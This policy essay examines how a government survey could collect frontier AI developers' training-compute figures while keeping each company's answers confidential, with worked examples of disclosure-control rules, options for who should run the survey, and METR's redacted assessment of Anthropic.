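Some benefits go only to companies that take part. Survey organizers could privately tell each participant how its largest run compares with the group's median, which would help Anthropic check its belief that it trains unusually efficiently. A company lobbying over thresholds would also have evidence that officials trust more than its own blog posts. If a voluntary survey works well, legislators might decide they don't need a harsher compulsory one.

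Naming the companies that took part is also an easy incentive to offer. It reveals none of their figures, and it makes a refusal visible to journalists, investors and the government. The pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation in the country running the survey, so it may do little to persuade a foreign developer.

### Free to join, bound by the rules

The simplest compromise lets each company choose whether to join but holds it to the survey's rules once it joins. A company would sign up for a fixed period, say eight quarters, and during it would use the survey's definitions and common counting rules, correct errors by a deadline, and file a form even when it had nothing to report. The 2024 proposal already contains most of these conditions.

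The fixed term matters most because, in the five-company example, it stops A from answering in the first year and dropping out in the second, just as its compute triples. A could still refuse to join, and strict terms make that more likely. The collecting body should therefore define its numbers strictly but not insist on many of them, since one total under a common definition is more useful than 16 boxes that each company fills in differently.

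### Results for those who answer

A survey can also give participants more detailed results than it gives the public. Everyone might get a yearly total, while participants also get quarterly results divided between training, experiments and serving customers. A company that puts 30% of its research compute into experiments could then learn that the group as a whole puts in 50%.

Giving participants more detailed results than the public makes answering worthwhile, but those participants are also the companies best able to work out each other's answers, and competition lawyers would have to approve an exchange between rivals. It also leaves the public with less information, although informing the public is one of the main reasons to run the survey. A milder version would let participants see the results perhaps three months before everyone else.

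The collecting body could instead promise to leave the forms unopened until companies with enough of the industry's compute have filed, so that no company reveals its figures for a useless total. The cut-off should be chosen carefully because it determines which companies can block the survey alone by not filing. In the example, if the cut-off is 80% of estimated compute, either A or B can block the survey, since the companies other than A have only 50% and those other than B have only 75%. If it is 60%, only A can block it.

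### A compulsory total and voluntary detail

A government with the legal power could require everyone in scope to answer the three questions on the short form suggested earlier for smaller runs (total, completion date and starting weights). Companies could then choose whether to report synthetic data, teacher models and the division of research compute.

In the example, the office would always have the full total of 100. Suppose that A and C decline to give details, and that B, D and E report that synthetic data made up 7 of their combined 35. Applying that 20% share to the full total gives an estimate of 20. The office can't be sure that A and C resemble the others, but it knows that together they used 65. If synthetic data made up between 10% and 40% of that 65, it accounted for between 13.5 and 33 of the industry's total. Without the compulsory totals, the office would not know how much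 compute the missing details covered.

This design is the best of the three for accuracy, because no company can distort the total by refusing to answer. However, a company that is compelled to answer may interpret every definition as narrowly as it legally can. A three-question form gives companies less opportunity to do this than a long one, and developers that object to giving details can leave them out.

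Any country can start a voluntary survey before it passes a law. In the United States, where Congress won't act before 2027, the survey could begin with the accord's six signatories and invite Microsoft and other developers to join. If it used the same three questions that a later law might require, the early figures would still be comparable after answering became compulsory. The office would have to keep publishing the total for the original participants alongside the new total, so that readers didn't mistake the addition of developers who had previously refused for a large increase in training.

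## Protecting answers when there are few respondents

Publishing only totals protects companies well when thousands answer, but when only five or six do, a rival can often subtract its own answer from the total and closely estimate another company's. Developers that expect this will be reluctant to answer.

### What rivals could learn

Rivals can roughly estimate a run's cost from its compute and learn part of the method from a breakdown by type of work. They can also guess at a developer's plans from quarterly figures, because a sudden jump suggests that a big model is coming.

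Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish has added a safety argument, writing in a post that publishing exactly what drives the company's progress "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable worry about methods but a much weaker reason to hide a yearly compute total, because knowing that a rival used 5 × 10^26 FLOP doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model.

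Secrecy also prevents outsiders from linking compute to particular models and from checking a company's claim to train more efficiently than its competitors. The survey should therefore withhold only what is necessary to keep answers confidential as promised.

### Three tests for a total

*Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* uses a table of salaries to explain the basic problem. If only one person falls into a category, any reader can see what that person earns. If two people do, each can subtract their own salary from the total to find the other's. Even a group of five is at risk if one member earns far more than the rest.

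Statistics offices use simple tests to catch these cases before publishing. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, covers three of them. In the formulas below, T is the total, x₁ is the largest answer, x₂ is the next largest, and so on.

- The *minimum-respondents rule* allows a total only if at least m companies contributed to it. A common choice for m is three.
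- The *dominance rule* allows it only if the n largest answers make up no more than k% of the total: x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ (k/100) × T
- The *p-percent rule* allows it only if the answers below the top two add up to at least p% of the largest: T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The p-percent rule protects the largest company's answer from being estimated too closely by the second-largest company, which can subtract more from the total than any other rival. The second-largest company's estimate is too high by exactly the amount that the smaller companies contributed, and the rule requires this error to be big enough to protect the answer. Merola (2018), in *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data*, shows that the dominance rule also amounts to a limit on how closely someone could estimate an answer.

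### Two groups of five

Suppose two countries each have five frontier developers, A to E, and the same total compute. Compute is spread fairly evenly in one country and concentrated among the largest developers in the other. The figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, and p is 15%.

| | Balanced group | Top-heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of A, B, C, D and E | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 60, 35, 2, 2, 1 |
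| Total | 100 | 100 |
| B's estimate of A (total minus B's own answer) | 70 | 65 |
| Sum of C, D and E | 20 | 5 |
| 15% of A's answer | 7.5 | 9 |
| p-percent rule | Pass | Fail |

Both groups pass the minimum-respondents rule, which doesn't depend on respondents' size. In the balanced group, B's estimate of A is 40% too high. In the top-heavy group, it is only 8% too high, so the office should withhold that group's total. A can also estimate B fairly closely in the top-heavy group by subtracting its own 60 from the total, which gives 40, or 14% above the true 35.

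A dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85% gives the same results, since the top two companies have 80% of the balanced total and 95% of the top-heavy one. The two rules give different results for a group with answers of 45, 43, 5, 4 and 3. The dominance rule blocks this total because the top two companies have 88% of it, but the p-percent rule allows it because B's estimate of A's answer would be 27% too high. Since a few companies do most frontier training, the p-percent rule is probably the better choice here. It withholds a total only when a company could use it to estimate another's answer closely.

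No value of p suits every survey. British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), allows different solutions for different datasets. The office should keep its chosen value secret. If B knows that p is 15% and sees the balanced group's published total, it can deduce that C, D and E together used at least 15% as much as A. That lowers B's upper limit for A from 70 to about 61.

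The p-percent rule also assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies, which is doubtful because outside researchers publish estimates of developers' compute. If those estimates put the combined use of C, D and E within 30% of the true 20, B knows that they used at least 14 and that A used at most 56. B's error falls from 40% to 12%, and the balanced group's total is no longer safe to publish. A variant called the (p,q)-rule allows for this by including q, the percentage error in what rivals already know.

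Several of the cloud providers that can measure their customers' compute also build AI models (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*), so some companies know more about their rivals than any published estimate would tell them. If B rents chips to C and D, it can subtract their answers as well as its own from the total, which leaves 54 for A and E together. Before it runs the test, the office should ask which respondents rent chips from other respondents, and it should treat B, C and D as one respondent.

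When a total fails the disclosure test, the exposed companies can still agree to let it be published. The US Department of Agriculture has used such waivers for its agricultural estimates. Every party at risk must consent, each can revoke consent, and the agreements come up for renewal every five years. In the top-heavy group, both A and B would have to sign.

*Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for disclosure-control software, calls the dominance and p-percent rules useless for counts. The usual test is a minimum count, but a count can pass it and still reveal individual answers. If the office reports that all five developers finished a run above 10^26 FLOP, readers learn that each of them did.

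### When a new company joins

Publishing separate totals with and without a new company, as the previous section recommended, keeps readers from mistaking its arrival for growth, but it also reveals the company's answer. Suppose the balanced group's total rises from 100 to 140 the next quarter, and a sixth company, F, joins the survey and reports 12. The office would publish 140 for the original five and 152 for all six, and the difference is F's exact answer. If the office also names the companies that take part, everyone knows whose answer it is.

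Leaving out the total for the original five helps only a little. Readers who believe those companies grew by 35% to 45% would expect 135 to 145 from them, and could estimate F at between 7 and 17.

The office can avoid the leak by treating newcomers as a separate group and testing that group under the same rules. Two newcomers aren't enough, because each could subtract its own answer from the group's total to find the other's. Until at least three have joined and the group passes the p-percent rule, the office could publish only the total for the original five. In an industry this small, F's compute could stay out of the published figures for years. Admitting new members on a fixed date each year would at least make it more likely that several join together.

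Private feedback to participants can reveal another company's answer in a similar way. The median of five answers is one company's exact answer, in this case C's 10. If an office told A that A's compute was five times the median, A could calculate C's answer. Telling A that its compute was "more than twice the median" would be safer and still useful.

### Narrower categories

Itemised answers make developers' figures easier to compare, but fewer companies contribute to each item, and one or two may dominate its total. Here is the balanced group's compute again, divided between three purposes.

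| Purpose | A | B | C | D | E | Total | C + D + E | 15% of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 45 | 13 | 2.7 |
| Experiments | 24 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 41 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Synthetic data | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 1.2 |
| All | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 | 20 | 7.5 |

The synthetic-data total fails, since 1 is less than 1.2. If the office left only that cell blank, a reader could subtract 45 and 41 from 100 to get the missing 14. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* calls the removal of a risky cell *primary suppression*, and the removal of safe cells to protect it *complementary suppression*. Here the office would also have to remove the figure for either training or experiments, so readers would lose the figures for two of the three purposes to protect one cell that makes up 14% of the total.

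Merging synthetic data with training is better. The combined answers of 26, 19, 7, 4 and 3 pass easily, and readers still see experiments separately. The office can collect answers in narrow categories to check that everyone counted the same things, then publish broader categories. The public then has to trust that the office checked properly.

### What other remedies cost

*Ranges* are the easiest fallback when a total fails. If the office says only that the top-heavy group used between 75 and 150, B can conclude that A used at most 115, which is nearly twice the true figure. However, ranges can hide big changes and exaggerate small ones. Compute could almost double from 76 to 149 without leaving the range, then rise to 151 and appear to have jumped. But at fivefold growth a year, an industry's total doubles about every five months, so a series of such ranges would still show the broad trend.

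*Growth rates* hide the totals, so readers can't compare the country with another one or tell how close its developers are to a legal threshold. The protection also fails if the total for any year is published, because readers can then convert the whole series of growth rates back into totals. A does 60% of the top-heavy group's training, so the group's growth rate mostly reflects A's.

*Delay* makes an answer less valuable to a rival without hiding it. After a year of fivefold growth, the old total is only a fifth of the new one, so a rival can learn little from it about anyone's current plans, but it is also less useful to an official who has to decide something now. A delay of three to six months might be a fair compromise for the total, but it wouldn't justify publishing a total that fails the p-percent rule.

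*Noise* means adding a random amount to the total before publishing it. If the office adds something between −10 and +10, B can no longer work out A's exact answer in the top-heavy group. But if the true total rises from 100 to 150, the published figures could show growth anywhere from 27% to 78%. The office must also draw the random number once and keep it. If it drew a new one for every edition of the same table, readers could average the editions and cancel the noise.

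The strictest form of noise, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one company's answer can change the odds of each possible published result. In its simplest version, the average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one company could add to the total and ε is how much leakage the office accepts. If Δ = 60, ε = 1 and the true total is 100, the published total will be off by 60 on average. The method suits a census of millions of people, where no single person affects the total much, but it would make a survey of five developers too inaccurate to be useful.

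For this survey, it is probably best to publish a rounded total if the total passes the disclosure test and a range if it doesn't. Both are easy to explain to the companies, and readers can see how much precision they have lost.

### Adding up answers that nobody sees

Companies may also worry about letting the collecting body see their answers. With *secure joint computation*, they can calculate a total without showing their answers to anyone. In a simple version, each company splits its answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two computers run by separate organisations. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so a company could split an answer of 50 into 812 and 238, because their sum, 1,050, counts as 50.

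| Company | Answer | Sent to computer X | Sent to computer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 812 | 238 |
| B | 30 | 145 | 885 |
| C | 10 | 467 | 543 |
| D | 6 | 990 | 16 |
| E | 4 | 321 | 683 |
| Sum, after wrapping | 100 | 735 | 365 |

Neither organisation can learn anything about A from 812 or 238 alone. Each publishes only its sum, and 735 + 365 = 1,100, which wraps to 100. The answers stay secret unless the two organisations collude. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls.

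The method protects the inputs but not the result, so B can still subtract its own 30 from the total of 100. The computers could jointly run the p-percent test and release the total only if it passes, but this takes more complicated calculations than addition.

Secure computation also has the serious drawback of hiding individual answers, so nobody can query a strange one. If company E types 40 instead of 4, the total becomes 136 and no one can tell which company made the mistake. Secure computation would work best for a single well-defined total, after a practice case has shown that every company calculates it the same way. It is a poor fit for a first survey, when the collecting body most needs to read the forms and ask questions.

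### Who should hold the forms

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly run the survey. The table compares them under American law.

| Collector | Legal protection | Subpoenas and information requests | Knowledge of AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Strong, with criminal penalties for disclosure | Largely out of reach of both | Weak |
| Regulator | Varies with the law it collects under | Can often refuse public requests, but Congress can demand answers | Mixed |
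| Industry body | Contract only | No public requests, but open to subpoena | Strong |
| Independent institute | Contract only | No public requests, but open to subpoena | Strong |

A federal law known as CIPSEA covers answers that a statistical agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality. The agency can use them only for statistics unless the respondent consents, and an official who wilfully discloses an answer faces up to five years in prison. The Census Bureau's own law goes further by also protecting respondents' file copies of their census forms from legal process. Congress added this protection in 1962 in response to a Supreme Court decision the year before that let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a paper company's copies. A developer facing lawsuits or investigations has good reason to care about this protection.

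Regulators understand the industry better than a census office does, but companies will expect a regulator to use their answers against them. A regulator can keep those answers from the public fairly well. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the public-records exemption for confidential business information has covered figures that a company normally keeps private and provides under a promise of confidentiality. The regulator can't use that exemption to withhold answers from Congress.

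An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has expert members, but those members are also the respondents, so outsiders may doubt its figures and non-members may not trust it with their data. Competition law is also a problem. American antitrust agencies once published a "safety zone" for health-care providers exchanging price and cost data, and other industries used it as a guide. It required a third party to run the survey, data more than three months old, at least five contributors to every statistic, and no contributor with more than 25% of a statistic's weight. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, and A's 50% share would have exceeded the 25% limit even while it was in force.

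An independent institute can have both the skill and the distance from developers, but it can promise confidentiality only by contract, and a contract can't override a valid subpoena. It could reduce this risk by deleting the forms once it has checked them, as long as the companies keep their own records in case the rules change. Holding the forms also makes its computers a target. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, which limits how many staff can see the most closely held material. Even so, attackers probed its systems in May 2026 and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it counted the episode as a near miss.

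The collector's country also matters. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A compute form requires far less from a developer than a model test, but a foreign office still can't assume that American developers will cooperate.

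In the United States, the best choice to run the survey is probably a statistical agency that brings in outside experts. The Census Bureau already swears in outside researchers, who then face the same penalties as its staff for disclosing confidential data. Engineers from a technical institute could read the forms on those terms, and the answers would stay under the agency's legal protection. Setting this up would be slow, so a voluntary pilot might have to start at an independent institute.

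### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best recent example of an institute receiving a developer's compute data in confidence. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the METR summary quoted by thezvi, the data included training compute in many domains, spending on AI agents over time, scores for unreleased models and records of efficiency improvements. METR staff also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and put some topics off limits in the interviews.

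In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

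The public still learned METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October.

Readers lost the most information about compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The full report includes estimates of how much compute, data and better algorithms each contributed, but the public version omits them. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. Outsiders therefore can't redo the calculation with different assumptions, which they would need to do to settle the dispute over how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from extra research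 compute. METR said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic's decision was right. Redacting details of methods is easier to justify than redacting something as coarse as the growth rate of training compute, which would help a competitor much less.

METR's access still helped people who couldn't see the data. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Because it had read both versions, METR could say publicly that the public one understated the acceleration overall. If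 the rules of a confidential survey allowed it, the body collecting the data could likewise say when a developer's public claims about compute didn't match its survey form.

Redactions have mattered much less in other METR reviews. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public evidence about their internal AI agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could approve which of this evidence was published but had no editorial control over the report. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out nothing else important to its conclusions. The causes of faster research are probably more sensitive than the risks studied in those reports, and compute figures are closer in sensitivity to those causes.

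In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Under a separate arrangement announced in October 2026, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly.

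The collecting body shouldn't negotiate over each publication in this way. If every respondent could strike out figures after seeing the results, company A could block an unwelcome total by calling it sensitive. The collecting body should settle the tests, the categories and the fallback ranges before the first form arrives. Companies should be able to object only if it has applied them wrongly.
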